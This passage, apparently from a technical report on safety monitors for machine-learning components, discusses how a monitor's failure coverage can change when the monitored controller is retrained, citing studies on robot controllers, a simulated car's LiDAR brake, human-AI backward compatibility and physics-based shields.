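These judges were learned monitors, and the answers came from separate models rather than from one model at several stages. In the clearest example, on fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering the answers through a judge narrowed the larger model's lead over a small model from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points but did not reverse it.

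*OGAM* (2026) found no such decline in coverage among four models that control robots. When the robots' instructions were reworded, the models succeeded in 48 to 92 percent of trials. A monitor that checks which object a model is paying attention to detected 87 to 100 percent of the failures, and the lowest figure was for the least successful model. But the two best models failed only 15 and 11 times, too few for a precise comparison. In most of the failures that the monitor missed, the model attended to the right object but failed to grasp or move it properly. If retraining eliminated confusion about objects but not these handling errors, this monitor's coverage would probably fall too.

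### Why the product bound still holds

The fall in coverage is consistent with the bound p × q from Littlewood and Rushby, because an imperfect monitor does not lower that bound. The LiDAR monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best, so q is 1 and the bound is the driver's own crash rate.

That bound fell from 0.50 to 0.29 crashes per kilometre between stages 2 and 5 in default traffic, while the car's actual crash rate rose from 0.120 to 0.125, still well below the bound. The monitor helped, but the researchers could establish this only by measurement, and each measurement was valid for only one version of the driver.

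Popov and Strigini distinguish partial checkers, whose specification lets some failures through, from complete checkers, whose specification covers every failure. A correctly implemented complete checker catches every failure of any component, so retraining the component cannot reduce the checker's coverage.

The daily transfer cap for a software assistant is complete in this sense, but only for one narrow property, the total amount transferred each day. The cap still holds if developers retrain the assistant or replace it with another model, although the new version may pay the wrong supplier more often.

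### Testing the pair after each retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the component and monitor together whenever the component changes. This is a lot of work because developers need about 300,000 hours of accident-free testing to claim, with 95 percent confidence, at most one accident per 100,000 hours.

Measuring coverage separately takes about as long. A component that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours takes 290,000 hours to produce the 29 failures needed to claim 90 percent coverage. Measuring coverage separately therefore saves time only if the figure still holds for later versions, or if engineers can produce failures faster.

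Testers can produce failures faster by deliberately inserting faults. Popov and Strigini find this reasonable for faults that cosmic rays cause in a computer, because a stronger beam of the same radiation should produce the same mix of faults more often. It is much less reliable for design faults, since a monitor's success against inserted faults may be unrelated to its success against real ones. Replaying recorded failures of an old driver has a similar weakness. It can reveal that somebody has broken the monitor, but it measures the monitor's coverage only for the old driver.

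Coverage alone also doesn't show whether a new version has made the system safer. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures: the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains, and the performance lost by using it. For the simulated car in default traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and about 0.17 at stage 5, while the remaining danger hardly changed. A developer choosing between the two versions should mainly compare the remaining danger.

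Developers can also check how many new mistakes a retrained component makes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with people as the monitors. Participants judged 150 objects with the help of an AI system and could accept its verdict or work out the answer at a cost. Halfway through, the system's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. Participants did better after the update if the new version made no new mistakes, but if it made new kinds of mistake, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when to distrust the system.

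Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In six tests with data on criminal reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, ordinary training produced scores of 40 to 76 percent. The old versions had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, so these were bigger changes than most updates. An extra training penalty for errors on examples the old version got right could raise the score, although a large enough penalty reduced accuracy. If the score is low, the old coverage figure may be wrong. The new component and the monitor still need testing together even when the score is high, because a few new mistakes can matter a great deal if the monitor misses them.

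Developers may also train the component on the monitor's alarms, as Phan and colleagues did with their simulated rover. Their monitor checked every command against the complete set of recoverable states, so fewer alarms meant less danger. With a partial monitor like the LiDAR brake, such training would concentrate on the failures the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would make coverage fall further, but did not test it.

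### Narrowing the claim

Instead of claiming a coverage figure, engineers can claim only the properties that the monitor always enforces. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested a monitor of this kind, called a shield, on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield replaced any unsafe command from the learned controller with the nearest safe one. A state counted as safe if the distance to each obstacle was at least

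mv²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The controller does not appear in this formula, so retraining it leaves the guarantee intact.

When Stolz and colleagues weakened the brakes or increased the mass without updating the shield, the vehicle began to hit obstacles. With a quarter of the original braking force, for example, it needs four times the distance to stop, but the old shield still reserved only the original distance. Updating the shield's values for mass and braking force eliminated the collisions at every setting, without retraining. Engineers who rely on such a shield therefore have to check it after a change of brakes, tyres or load.

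The simulated shield also received the exact position of every obstacle. On a real road, its guarantee would cover only obstacles its sensors detect. The rate of crashes with undetected obstacles would still depend on how the learned controller drives, so developers would have to measure that rate again for each new version of the controller.
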